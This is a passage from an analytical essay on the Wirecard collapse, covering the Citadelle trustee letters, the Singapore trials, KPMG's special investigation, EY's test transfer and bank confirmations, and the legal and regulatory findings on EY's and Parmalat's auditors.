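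O'Sullivan instigated five more, which *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years' jail for S'porean over offences* (Alkhatib, 2025) dates to March 2017. Bellenhaus told the Munich court that in later years he made the documents himself. He said he produced confirmations in Citadelle's name and fake bank statements, which Citadelle received and forwarded to EY.

Bellenhaus's testimony is hard to reconcile with Geschonneck's statement that there were no bank documents for 2016 to 2018. The fake statements may have concerned other years, or EY may have had some that KPMG never received. The FinTelegram blog post *Wirecard Trial In Singapore Over Falsified Documents And Mission Millions Started!* adds that five of the 13 letters named bank accounts that did not exist. If that is right, the other letters may have cited real accounts and misstated only the balances.

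Shanmugaratnam issued the letters in Citadelle's name and so took responsibility for them, but he may not have signed every document that bore the company's name. Wirecard's insolvency administrator presented a 2016 Citadelle confirmation with visibly manipulated signatures. The Bundestag's committee of inquiry asked its investigators whether EY had held an electronic copy of that confirmation.

A common explanation is that EY was fooled because it accepted paperwork from Wirecard itself. Press reports on the investigation commissioned by the German parliament, quoted in Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*, said that EY's evidence had come from the company's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks. The letters of May 2016 are also consistent with this explanation.

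But this account does not explain the whole fraud. The letters of 29 March 2016 came to EY from Citadelle itself, on its real letterhead, and its real director had sent them in answer to EY's request. Even if Bellenhaus's later documents had been the only ones, a phone call to Citadelle would not have exposed them, because Citadelle was forwarding them. EY was dealing with a dishonest confirming party, and stricter rules about who mails the letters would not have changed their contents. In this respect Citadelle was closer to the invented Canadian suppliers at McKesson & Robbins than to Bank of America.

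Wirecard's managers therefore controlled the evidence, but they controlled some of the letters through the source that issued them. Checks for forgery would have done little to expose the March 2016 letters, which were genuine in the narrow sense that they came from their stated source.

The last of the 13 letters dates from April 2018, so none of them can have supported the audit of the 2018 accounts, which EY was carrying out in 2019. KPMG found that trustee letters supported the balances for that year too. The Singapore convictions don't cover those letters, which may be among the forgeries Bellenhaus testified to making.

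### Why the books always matched the letters

Comparing a company's books with a confirmation is useful only if the two come from different sources. They normally do, because the company records each payment as it arrives.

Wirecard's accountants took the escrow balances from the trustee's letters instead of recording each payment. Each quarter the trustee sent a letter giving one figure for each Wirecard company, with no list of payments, and the accountants adjusted their books to that figure in a single entry. Suppose the books showed €100 million in escrow at the end of March and the June letter gave €130 million. The accountants would add €30 million to the escrow balance and subtract €30 million from what the partners owed. They inferred from the trustee's figure that the partners had paid €30 million, without having recorded which partner paid or when.

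The auditor then asks the trustee for the balance, the trustee writes €130 million, and the books show €130 million. KPMG found no differences between the amounts in Wirecard's books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY. The figures were bound to match as long as the trustee told EY what he had told Wirecard. Comparing them could catch a typing error but could not show whether the money existed, because the books contained no independent information about that.

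The May 2016 letters suggest that the figures came from Wirecard itself. Bellenhaus asked for a letter about a balance at 31 March, the end of a quarter, and specified the sum. If this was one of the quarterly letters the accountants worked from, which seems likely, a Wirecard manager chose a number, the trustee put it on his letterhead, the accountants entered it in the books, and the auditor checked the books with the trustee. Most of the accounting staff could have done their work honestly.

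The bookings also hid the link between the money and the business that had supposedly earned it. In a real account, an auditor could try to match a partner's quarterly statement to a payment. Because the bookings showed only one lump sum a quarter, KPMG couldn't connect any movement in escrow with a particular debt. EY had year-end letters from the partners stating what they still owed, but if the partners were part of the scheme, those letters had the same weakness as the trustee's.

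A document from another source, such as an OCBC statement or a record from the bank that had supposedly sent a partner's money, could have revealed that the balances did not exist. The only known mismatch came in March 2016, when Shanmugaratnam answered EY without a script.

### The Singapore cases

By February 2023, Singapore had charged seven people in connection with Wirecard for offences including criminal breach of trust, falsification of accounts and money laundering, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Statement on Wirecard* (2023). Shanmugaratnam and O'Sullivan went on trial together that July, and the hearings took 26 days over more than a year and a half. On 22 September 2025 the court convicted Shanmugaratnam on 13 counts of falsifying accounts, one for each letter, and O'Sullivan on five counts of instigating him.

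The court found that Shanmugaratnam had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors. Wirecard could be a victim even though two of its executives had supplied the wording, because its supervisory board, accounting department and shareholders relied on the letters. The court also found that his motive was to keep up his business relationship with O'Sullivan, Marsalek and Bellenhaus. An auditor who had asked about Citadelle's clients in 2016 could have discovered part of that motive.

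Prosecutors asked for eight and a half to ten years in prison for Shanmugaratnam and six to seven for O'Sullivan. They argued that the sums were large, the offences crossed borders and the case had harmed Singapore's standing as a financial centre. Shanmugaratnam's lawyer asked for three years, arguing that no evidence showed her client was directly involved in the cases against Marsalek and Bellenhaus. O'Sullivan's lawyer asked for a heavy fine or 16 weeks in jail, arguing that nothing showed his client had benefited and that nobody had misappropriated funds. On 6 January 2026 the judge sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years and O'Sullivan to six and a half.

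In a smaller case, a second company, Strategic Corporate Investments, also wrote letters about Wirecard's money. O'Sullivan owned the firm, and its sole director was Shanmugaratnam's brother, Thilagaratnam, who received $500 a month and had agreed to take no part in running it. The Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* describes seven letters that Strategic produced between 29 March 2016, the day Citadelle reversed its answer, and April 2018. Wirecard's auditors had asked how much Strategic held for Wirecard. Shanmugaratnam prepared the replies, addressed to Wirecard, and Thilagaratnam signed them without looking at the company's bank account, although he was its only signatory.

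The highest balance in those letters was €54,718,880.76. Unlike Citadelle's figure, this one came from real payments. Strategic had received exactly that sum from Wirecard between December 2014 and September 2015, but the money had since gone to other parties. An auditor who traced Wirecard's transfers to Strategic would have found the full amount and could easily have concluded that the letters were true. Only the balance on the date in question would have shown that the money had gone. Thilagaratnam pleaded guilty in January 2024 to failing to use reasonable diligence as a director. The court sentenced him to four weeks in prison and barred him from acting as a director for five years.

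Shanmugaratnam and O'Sullivan both said they would appeal against their convictions and sentences. O'Sullivan was free on bail pending his appeal until police arrested him on 9 March 2026. *Briton sentenced to jail in January over Wirecard-linked offences has bail revoked* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that police found pictures on his phone of two passports in his name, one from Vanuatu, and that he had been looking into accommodation there. The judge revoked his bail two days after the arrest. The two men also had three further charges pending between them.

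## Why did a six-month special investigation still not settle whether Wirecard's money existed?

On 15 October 2019 the Financial Times published internal Wirecard documents that listed 34 supposed customers of one of the three TPA partners. Eight had shut down by the time the documents credited them with sales in 2017, and another 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. On 31 October Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the company's management, hired KPMG to investigate.

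KPMG worked on the case until late April 2020 and sent staff to Dubai and the Philippines. It still could not say whether the TPA revenue was real, mainly because almost all its evidence came from Wirecard or from people Wirecard did business with. In June the two banks that supposedly held the money told EY that the accounts did not exist.

### What KPMG was hired to do

KPMG investigated specific allegations about the TPA business, loans to merchants, and Wirecard's dealings in Singapore and India, mostly for the years 2016 to 2018. Unlike an annual auditor, it gave no opinion on Wirecard's accounts as a whole. In some cases it applied a higher standard of evidence than an auditor would, for instance by tracing transactions back to their origin. An auditor might accept a partner's letter stating what it owed Wirecard, but KPMG also wanted the card payments behind that debt, the contracts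 with the merchants, and a bank statement showing that the partner had paid.

KPMG decided for itself which checks to make. Alexander Geschonneck testified that it also reserved the right to publish its report if Wirecard did not, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 8. Sitzung* (2020), the transcript of a parliamentary inquiry hearing. But KPMG could not compel anyone to cooperate. Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews and delivered some documents months late. The partners did not provide their card data for 2016 and 2017, and KPMG never received their contracts with merchants.

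### The move to Manila

When KPMG began work, the escrow money was supposedly in Singapore, with Citadelle as trustee. Wirecard then told KPMG that Citadelle had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019 and recommended an Asian law firm as its successor. The new trustee had supposedly moved the money in December to two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI).

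KPMG asked whether Wirecard had checked the law firm's reliability and independence, and received no evidence that it had. The firm had become trustee in November 2019, but the management board's resolution appointing it was dated 20 February 2020. Wirecard also had no new written contract with the firm. The firm had only agreed with the previous trustee to take over the old terms.

EY learned of the move on 29 January 2020, at a meeting with KPMG and Wirecard. In the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2021), Christian Orth, the EY partner in charge of professional practice in Germany, said the news set off a "fire alarm" in his head and was the turning point for him.

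The change of trustee made the earlier balances much harder to check. Citadelle no longer answered requests, so KPMG could not get statements from the Singapore bank for 2016 to 2018. The new accounts dated from December 2019, so even a genuine balance in Manila would not have shown that the money existed in those years.

A real transfer would have left records at both the sending and receiving banks, which KPMG could have matched. But KPMG received copies of statements from only the Philippine side, and could not establish where the money had come from.

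### From bank statements to bank confirmations

On 19 February KPMG received electronic copies of statements for two accounts at one of the Philippine banks, both in the new trustee's name. Each showed a deposit of €1,000 on 1 December and another deposit on 16 December, but KPMG left the amount of the later deposit out of its published report. If the copies were genuine, they proved that the trustee, a law firm in Manila, had money in the bank. They did not mention Wirecard, so the money could have belonged to any of the firm's clients.

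Almost everything KPMG received during the investigation was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate, and it assumed that the copies matched their originals.

On 4 March a delegation visited the office of the trustee, whom Orth named as Mark Tolentino, and a branch of each bank. The group included EY's audit partner Martin Dahmen, two KPMG managers, lawyers for the supervisory board, Wirecard staff and Jan Marsalek. At one branch an employee told the visitors that the bank held the balances for Wirecard. Orth later testified that staff at both banks had confirmed the accounts, but KPMG reported an assurance from only one bank.

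This answer linked the money to Wirecard more strongly than anything in the statements did, and it came from someone who really worked at a bank. But a branch employee may be dishonest, or may only be repeating what the customer has said about who owns the money. An answer given in person is little better than one given by telephone unless the visitor knows that the employee has checked the ledger and has authority to answer for the bank.

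The next day KPMG received copies of statements from the other bank. They also showed a €1,000 deposit followed by another payment on 16 December, and did not mention Wirecard either.

The strongest documents were confirmations from both banks, dated 16 and 17 March and addressed to EY. They identified Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners, the parties for whom the trustee held the money. Unlike Citadelle's letters, they appeared to come from the banks themselves. If they were genuine, the money existed at the end of 2019.

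EY had the confirmations on paper and in electronic form, and gave KPMG scans. KPMG wanted its own confirmations, sent to it directly by the department at each bank that normally handled such requests. KPMG was told that the pandemic had delayed them, so in its report of 27 April it wrote that it could not yet judge how reliable the March documents were.

KPMG also found that, for both accounts at one bank, the confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the balance on the statements. KPMG was told that the trustee had opened each account with €1,000 of his own money, which the statements included and the confirmations left out.

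This explanation was reasonable, but it required the bank to know who owned which part of the money, and the statements named only the trustee as owner. The sum was trivial, but the discrepancy mattered because two documents drawn from one real ledger should agree, whereas a forger making them separately could easily forget the opening deposit. Someone at the bank's head office could have settled the matter by looking up the account.

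### Two hundred million matching records

During 2019 Wirecard moved the processing of TPA payments to its own computer platform, which let it supply transaction data without asking the partners. On 15 April 2020 it gave KPMG more than 200 million records for December 2019. The records covered 863 merchant accounts and payments in yen, dollars and euros.

KPMG added up the records for each partner and compared the totals with the partners' statements of their December business. The differences ranged from zero to 0.017%. For two partners, KPMG could also compare the figures merchant by merchant. It then matched the partners' statements to Wirecard's books and looked for odd patterns in the data, such as unusually large payments or empty fields. Wirecard was able to answer KPMG's questions, and KPMG reported no significant doubts so far about the data's authenticity.

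The match is weak evidence that the business existed, just as the match between Wirecard's books and Citadelle's letters was weak evidence, because one party could have invented both sets of figures. Comparing them would then show only whether that party had kept them consistent.

Probability gives a way to measure how weak it is. A piece of evidence changes the odds that a claim is true according to this rule:

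odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose the records had a 99% chance of matching the partners' statements if the business was real, and a 95% chance if someone had invented both. The second figure is high because anyone inventing both would make sure they agreed. For someone who first thought the business equally likely to be real or invented, the match raises the probability that it was real from 50% to only 51%. Ten times as many records would not help, since a computer can generate two billion as easily as 200 million.

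The closeness of the match is also weak evidence that the payments were real. The largest difference in December was about 1/300 of the 5% that Wirecard's staff had supposedly tolerated in earlier years. Independent systems often disagree a little because of refunds or exchange rates. If both sets of figures came from the same database, we would expect them to match almost perfectly, whether or not the payments in it were real.

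KPMG's search for odd patterns was more useful because it could have exposed carelessly invented payments, though it would not have exposed real card payments copied from another business.

Markus Braun's lawyers say in *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, their response to the criminal charges, that the partners' transaction data were authentic. Even if they are right, a genuine card payment shows only that a shopper paid a merchant, not that Wirecard earned a fee on the payment or that anyone put that fee into escrow.

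KPMG knew its work on the data was unfinished. It planned to examine how Wirecard had extracted the records, compare them with payments into the trustee's accounts, and ask a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions. The last two checks would have involved outsiders. If the merchants were real and KPMG found their addresses independently, they could have said whether they had made the sales.

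KPMG looked up some of the supposed customers. Wirecard had said that the 34 names in the newspaper were only labels for groups of merchants. KPMG asked for a list of the companies behind the labels for 2016 to 2018 and never received it, but it did get a list of 33 companies for 2019 and found 32 of them in official company registers. This showed that the 32 companies existed but not that they were customers of Wirecard, because anyone can copy a name from a public register.

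### Documents made on request

At least one document that KPMG asked for was forged. Wirecard had received €50 million in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts, and KPMG wanted to see von Erffa's instruction authorising the payment. None existed, so von Erffa made one in early 2020. He admitted this to prosecutors, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2022). He denied any part in the wider fraud.

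KPMG had good reason to ask for the instruction, since a payment out of escrow should have left one and its absence would have been informative. But by asking Wirecard for it, KPMG told von Erffa what was missing and gave him time to supply it. The trustee or the bank should also have had a copy of any genuine instruction, and KPMG could have requested that copy and compared it with Wirecard's.

Wirecard had told KPMG that staff checked the partners' figures on screen in meetings in 2016 and 2017, and that no formal minutes of those meetings existed. But on 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG finished its report, EY handed over minutes for both years. Either Wirecard's earlier answer was wrong or somebody wrote the minutes afterwards. KPMG noted the contradiction but did not resolve it.

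On 22 April, Wirecard also supplied many of the missing price agreements with the partners. KPMG used them to check the revenue calculations but had no time to test whether they were authentic, and it stated that it had not authenticated documents delivered on or after 17 April. A deadline therefore favoured Wirecard, because the later it sent documents, the less time KPMG had to examine them.

### KPMG's conclusion and Wirecard's announcements

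KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the TPA revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It called this an "obstacle to the investigation" and blamed weaknesses in Wirecard's organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. This finding described the evidence accurately, but a company could present it as proof that it had done nothing wrong.

On 28 April, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting and nothing that required a change to the accounts for 2016 to 2018. Wirecard acknowledged that KPMG had not obtained all the data it needed, but said this was because of "increased forensic requirements" and insisted that the evidence had been sufficient for an ordinary audit. Geschonneck, who led the KPMG team, later testified that it had followed standard procedures.

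Wirecard also announced that the December data had revealed no deviations between "reported revenues and account balances". KPMG had not tested that claim. It had compared transaction records with the partners' statements and Wirecard's books, but not yet with money arriving in the trustee's accounts.

On 3 May, Wirecard went further in its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020). It called the December data "concrete proof" of that month's revenue and claimed that KPMG had verified 97% of Wirecard's client relationships "beyond doubt". That figure apparently came from KPMG having found 32 of 33 companies in registers. Wirecard treated KPMG's failure to confirm the revenue as a formality, listing "neither confirmed nor disproved" among the phrases that it said end every forensic investigation.

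Prosecutors charged Braun with market manipulation over an earlier announcement, on 22 April, alleging that he knew KPMG had met an obstacle and left it out. The night before the announcement, the supervisory board's chairman had sent Braun and his colleagues a text that disclosed the obstacle. On the 22nd, a KPMG partner, Sven-Olaf Leitz, wrote to Braun that it would be appropriate to say that obstacles had prevented KPMG from establishing various facts. Wirecard published its own version of the announcement less than three hours later.

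Braun's lawyers, who quote both messages in their brief, reply that Wirecard was still delivering important documents, that its outside lawyer had helped draft the announcement, and that neither KPMG nor the supervisory board issued a correction. They also quote minutes in which Leitz said the new material would make a "huge difference" to the draft. The material improved some parts of the report, but the final version still described the obstacle. Leitz's message shows that KPMG thought investors should hear about the obstacle that evening, even though more documents were coming.

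### The test transfer

EY meanwhile had asked for a transfer of some of the escrow money to Europe, which would be harder to fake than a document. Dahmen raised the idea in March during a stop in Dubai on the way back from Manila. EY first suggested transferring about €100 million. On 12 May it requested €440 million, about a quarter of the total, with €110 million to come from each of the four accounts.

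EY was to decide when the money moved, how long it stayed in Europe and when it went back. According to Orth, no auditing standard calls for such a test. The supervisory board had reservations about such a large intervention in the business, and from about 15 May all three partners objected to losing their security, even temporarily. Marsalek reportedly thought the transfer was a good idea, which astonished Orth. The money never arrived, and EY received one explanation after another for the delay.

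Most of this account comes from Orth's testimony to the Bundestag, and he had an interest in showing that EY had been thorough. But he gave exact sums and dates, he faced prosecution if he lied, and several people outside EY could have contradicted him. EY very probably did make the request.

A transfer is a stronger test than a letter because anyone can easily produce a letter confirming €440 million, but they must first obtain the money to send it. The auditor can also check that the money has arrived at a bank the trustee does not control, instead of relying on written confirmation from Manila.

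Suppose that a transfer would have an 80% chance of arriving if the money existed and a 5% chance if it did not, because a fraudster might manage to borrow enough. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the money existed would raise that to 94% after the transfer arrived. These figures are only illustrative, but the transfer test would be far more informative than the matching records under any plausible assumptions.

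The details of EY's request made it harder to use borrowed money. A fraudster who knew the date could arrange a loan for a day or two, but not easily for a period that the auditor could extend at will. Drawing on all four accounts at once would also have prevented anyone from using the same €110 million four times. Even a successful transfer would have left three quarters of the balance untested, and it would not have shown who owned the money or how Wirecard had earned it.

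A transfer that fails to arrive is harder to interpret, because a real trustee might also refuse to release money that protects someone else. On the same assumptions, a failed transfer would lower the probability that the money existed from 50% to about 17%, which was enough to suspect fraud, but EY still needed proof.

### The banks' answer

Orth said two other details bothered him. One was a small irregularity in how the March confirmations had come back, for which EY had received a good explanation. The other came from the Philippine banks' annual reports, which had since been published. Euro deposits as large as Wirecard claimed should have been visible in the banks' foreign currency figures, and one bank's figures appeared too small to include them. Neither Wirecard nor its trustee could influence those figures.

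Orth testified that a 10 June draft from KPMG's continuing work gave the impression that both the TPA business and the escrow accounts were real. Geschonneck had told the inquiry that extending the investigation to December 2019 had not produced adequate evidence either. These statements could both be true if the draft reported encouraging results without calling them sufficient. But each man was defending his own firm, and a reader would need the draft to judge whose description was more accurate.

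With the transfer still outstanding, EY contacted the banks again, this time at board level. Orth called this completely unusual and said EY had been lucky to get through. The boards told EY that the accounts did not exist, and on 16 June EY received written notice that the March confirmations were "spurious" and unauthorised.

EY informed BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and called the chairman of the supervisory board at about half past five that afternoon. The chairman asked several times whether EY was certain, then said EY must realise that it was pulling the plug on the company. On a later call, Braun insisted that it was a huge misunderstanding. When Orth repeated that the accounts did not exist, Braun answered that surely Orth didn't believe he would let somebody steal €2 billion from him.

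Wirecard had planned to publish its 2019 results on 18 June, but instead it announced that the two banks could not match the account numbers to any accounts (Philstar, 2020). The company had already warned that lenders could demand repayment of up to €2 billion if it did not publish audited accounts by 19 June (Fortune, 2020). Braun suggested in a video that Wirecard might itself be the victim of a large fraud.

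BDO and BPI both publicly denied that Wirecard was a customer. BDO called its document a fake with forged signatures of bank officers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Wirecard crashes 40% as search for missing US$2.1 bil turns to Philippines* (2020). The documents for BPI listed more than €800 million, according to Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020). Euromoney's *Wirecard* reported that the banks suspended junior employees who had apparently handled the forgeries. This suggests that the forgers had help inside the banks from employees who could handle a document but could not create a balance of hundreds of millions of euros in the ledger.

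On 21 June the Philippine central bank said that the money had never entered the country's financial system, according to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines* (2020). In a statement carried by Business Travel News Europe, Wirecard then also conceded that its earlier descriptions of the TPA business were wrong, and said it was examining whether, and to what extent, the business had actually been run for its benefit. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June, and four days later EY formally refused to approve its 2019 accounts.

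## Were the auditors at fault?

A careful auditor can be deceived, so a forged letter in the file does not prove that the audit was bad. Fault depends on what the standards required at the time and how the auditor responded when something looked wrong. Germany's audit regulator has found that EY breached its duties at Wirecard. The courts have mostly ruled on other matters, such as who may sue an auditor and in what kind of case, so their rulings are much weaker evidence about the quality of the audits than the headlines suggest.

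### What the standards required

The version of ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, that covered the Wirecard years requires auditors to "maintain control over external confirmation requests", much as the American standard does. If something casts doubt on a reply, the auditor must "obtain further audit evidence to resolve those doubts". An auditor who decides that a reply is unreliable must reconsider the risk of fraud and what other checks the audit needs.

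German auditors worked under their own profession's version, IDW PS 302. It contained the same duties but was stricter about banks, since auditors were generally expected to get a confirmation from every bank the company dealt with. The escrow account at the Singapore bank OCBC belonged to the trustee, Citadelle, so EY could argue that Wirecard had no dealings with OCBC and that the trustee was the right party to ask. But Wirecard reported the money as its own cash, and the rule exists so that auditors check reported cash with the bank that holds it. On that reading, a letter from the trustee was a poor substitute for a confirmation from OCBC.

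Auditors also have a general duty of professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. But the international standard on fraud lets them accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and it warns that collusion can make false evidence persuasive. EY therefore cannot be blamed merely for failing to recognise a false letter. The harder question is whether it had reasons to doubt the letters, and what it did about them.

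In October 2002, a few months before the Bonlat audit, Consob recommended auditing principles that Italian accountancy bodies had adapted from the international standards. Under the ISA 505 of that time, auditors were already supposed to send confirmation requests themselves, check that they were properly addressed and have replies sent directly to them.

Grant Thornton would therefore have broken one of the most basic rules of the procedure if it gave Parmalat the request to post, but would have made a smaller mistake if it posted the request itself to an address it hadn't checked. Nobody has established what it did, so its fault over this letter is harder to prove than people often assume.

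### Parmalat's auditors in court

Italian police arrested Lorenzo Penca, the head of Grant Thornton's Italian firm, and his partner Maurizio Bianchi on 31 December 2003. The international Grant Thornton network expelled the Italian firm the following month. The Milan court found that the audit certificates were false and convicted Calisto Tanzi for his part in them, but his conviction does not establish whether the auditors lied or somebody fooled them.

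The American cases over Parmalat are easy to misread. Enrico Bondi, who took charge of the company after its collapse, sued its banks and auditors to recover money for it. Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed three of these suits in 2009. They were against Grant Thornton and Bank of America, which Bondi had accused of helping Parmalat's former executives loot the company.

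Kaplan's decision depended on whose fraud it was. Suppose a company's finance chief uses false accounts to borrow €100 million. The company spends €90 million on a new dairy, and he steals the rest. A company can act only through people, so the law generally treats what he did for the company as the company's own act. The company then can't sue someone who helped with the fraud, because courts don't usually let one wrongdoer recover from another for a wrong they committed together. There is an exception for an employee who acted purely against the company, for instance by emptying its bank account and disappearing.

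Bondi relied on that exception, arguing that the insiders had siphoned off billions for themselves and that Parmalat had gained nothing. Kaplan answered that the fraud counted as Parmalat's own because the company had "raised and spent millions of euros for corporate purposes" through these transactions, even if some of the people involved meant to steal part of the money.

On this reasoning, Parmalat would have lost even if Grant Thornton's partners had designed Bonlat. Kaplan did not have to decide whether they had, or whether anyone had properly checked the Bank of America letter, so the dismissal does not show that the audit was sound. A federal appeals court later set aside the rulings in the Grant Thornton cases because the cases belonged in an Illinois state court.

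The rule Kaplan applied has a reasonable justification, since without it a company could raise billions by fraud, spend the money, and then recover the losses from its advisers. But the rule is an odd fit for auditing, because part of an auditor's job is to find fraud by managers, and the worse that fraud is, the stronger the auditor's defence. And after a bankruptcy, the people who lose out under the rule are mostly creditors who took no part in the fraud.

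Investors who had bought Parmalat's securities did not face this obstacle, because nobody could treat the managers' fraud as the investors' own. They sued the same audit firms over the same accounts, and in 2009 Deloitte agreed to pay them $8.5 million and Grant Thornton $6.5 million. Deloitte had already settled with Parmalat itself in 2007 for $149 million. Bank of America paid $100 million to settle a separate suit in which, according to Courthouse News, Bondi had originally asked for $10 billion.

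Settlements are weak evidence of fault, because a firm may pay to avoid years of legal costs or the small chance of a ruinous verdict. Still, $149 million is a lot to pay just to end a lawsuit. Deloitte agreed to it two years before Kaplan's ruling, when it could not know that Parmalat's claims might fail on other grounds. It presumably thought it had a real chance of losing.

### What investigators found in EY's work

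The evidence about EY is better because outsiders have read its files. The Bundestag's committee of inquiry appointed Martin Wambach, an auditor at the German firm Rödl & Partner, as its special investigator. The Irish Times reported in 2021 that his team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including working papers and 40,000 e-mails.

Wambach found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had missed signs of fraud risk, had not fully followed professional guidelines, and had relied on executives' answers to key questions. He could not understand, from the documents he had seen, how EY could give the 2016 accounts an unqualified opinion, according to a federal court judgment reprinted in WPK Magazin (2026), the journal of Germany's chamber of auditors.

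In an addendum on the 2018 audit, Wambach examined how EY had tested the third-party business. Wirecard's data were not detailed enough to check individual transactions. EY seems to have validated the revenue only indirectly, through letters in which the partners and the trustee stated balances. Those letters contained inconsistencies that could have alarmed EY. Wambach also thought EY should have examined the payment systems of two partners, Al Alam and Senjo, which it had not done completely or consistently.

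Florian Toncar, a member of parliament for the Free Democrats, called the addendum "50 pages of dynamite for EY". His reaction is evidence of how the committee received the findings, but politicians investigating a national scandal have reasons to use strong words. Wambach also had the benefit of hindsight, and his firm competes with EY. But he worked from EY's own papers, and it is difficult to see how a rival could have invented a missing check in them. EY said it could not comment on an addendum it had not received. It also opposed publishing the unredacted report, which made it harder for outsiders to test Wambach's conclusions.

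KPMG's Alexander Geschonneck testified that there were no bank documents for the escrow accounts, which supports the same conclusion. Some of KPMG's tests went beyond a normal audit, but asking for a bank statement for €1 billion of reported cash was not an unusual request.

In April 2023 the audit regulator, APAS, ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies, which include listed companies and banks. EY could still renew its existing contracts. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* called the penalty the harshest regulatory consequence EY Germany had faced. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size. EY probably lost more from the bar and from clients who moved business elsewhere, among them Commerzbank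 and the asset manager DWS.

APAS also sanctioned five members of the audit staff. It could not sanction another seven because they had handed back their audit licences and were no longer under its authority. The firm and the individuals could appeal.

APAS's decision is the most direct official answer to whether EY was at fault. It covers how EY conducted the audits. APAS did not have to show that better work would have exposed the fraud or saved anyone money, though a court would need to consider both when awarding damages.

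### EY's defence

EY has said that its auditors worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith", and that a collusive fraud deceived them. EY has three serious arguments, and each is partly right.

EY says it relied on the trustee because of Singapore's bank secrecy law. The law does forbid banks to disclose a customer's affairs, and OCBC's customer was the trustee, Citadelle. OCBC could not simply have answered a German auditor's letter about Citadelle's balance, and Wirecard could not release the bank from its duty of secrecy. An auditor in that position might honestly conclude that the trustee's word was the best evidence available.

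But the law allows a bank to disclose information with the customer's written permission. EY could have asked Citadelle's director to sign that permission, and could have told Wirecard that it would not approve the accounts without it. A genuine trustee would have had little reason to refuse, so a refusal would have been a warning sign. The secrecy law explains why EY could not expect OCBC to reply to its letters, but not why EY accepted the trustee's letters for several years without bank evidence.

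EY has a stronger argument when it points to collusion. The trustee and senior Wirecard staff worked together on the false letters. Audit procedures rely on people inside and outside a company not all telling the same lie. If they do, most of the usual comparisons show no discrepancy.

Collusion excuses an auditor for believing a convincing lie, but some of the lies told to EY were unconvincing. The duty to resolve doubts applied from March 2016, when the trustee at first denied holding any Wirecard money, yet EY settled for Wirecard's explanation and a new letter from the trustee. EY could also have investigated Citadelle itself, whether or not anyone was lying about the balance. Wambach's finding that EY relied on oral assurances from executives also weakens the collusion defence, because the main reason not to rely on such assurances is that executives may be dishonest.

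EY can also say that it exposed the fraud itself. After KPMG's special investigation failed to settle the matter, EY demanded a test transfer and then went to the boards of the Philippine banks.

This record makes it very unlikely that EY as a firm was knowingly part of the fraud in 2020. It is weaker evidence against negligence. By then newspapers had published detailed allegations and the trustee had just been replaced in the middle of a special investigation, so EY had far more reason for suspicion than in an ordinary year. Standards allow effort to rise with risk, and it would be unfair to expect a nine-figure test transfer in every audit, but EY did not need one to find out about Citadelle or to insist on a bank statement. Its actions in 2020 also show that it could work around an uncooperative client when it thought the matter serious enough.

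The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that EY's auditors were negligent, most clearly in the 2015 audit, when the contradictory letters arrived, and in the years that APAS examined. There is no comparable evidence that they knew the money was missing. This difference matters a great deal to people trying to recover their losses.

### Who can recover money from EY

In May 2022 a Munich court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void, at the request of the company's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé. Under German law, accounts that seriously overstate a company's assets can be void, and the dividend decisions based on Wirecard's accounts were void too. The court established that the accounts EY had approved were wrong, but did not decide whether EY should have noticed.

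German law strongly protects auditors against claims for carelessness. A negligent auditor generally owed damages only to the company it had audited, and for a listed company the law at the time capped them at €4 million per audit, even for gross negligence. Investors and lenders usually have to prove something worse, such as conduct so reckless that the courts treat it as a deliberate wrong. Lisa Paus, a Green member of the committee, said it was hard to imagine courts not finding gross negligence, but that finding alone would have done little to help investors recover their losses.

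Investors sue EY anyway because there is nobody else worth suing. Fiedler's *BGH* (2025) reports that Wirecard's insolvency estate holds about €650 million, while some 50,000 shareholders have registered claims of about €8.5 billion. Even if the shareholders received the whole estate, they would get less than eight cents for each euro claimed. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, ruled that they rank below ordinary creditors. FGS's *Wirecard Ruling* (2025) concludes that shareholders will almost certainly receive nothing from the estate.

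Many shareholders had hoped to pursue EY together. Germany has a model-case procedure for investors, in which one court decides the questions common to thousands of suits while the individual suits wait. The lead plaintiff against EY was a bank employee from Hesse who had lost half a million euros on Wirecard securities. But until July 2024, the procedure covered only claims about false public information to the capital market.

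In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court, the BayObLG, held that EY's audit opinion was not public information from EY, because Wirecard's management had published it with the accounts. It made no difference whether investors accused EY of committing a wrong itself or of helping Wirecard to commit one (BayObLG, *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025*, 2025). The lead plaintiff and 1,076 others appealed, and 566 more joined them, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected all the appeals in a decision that became public in October 2026 (Knauth, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026).

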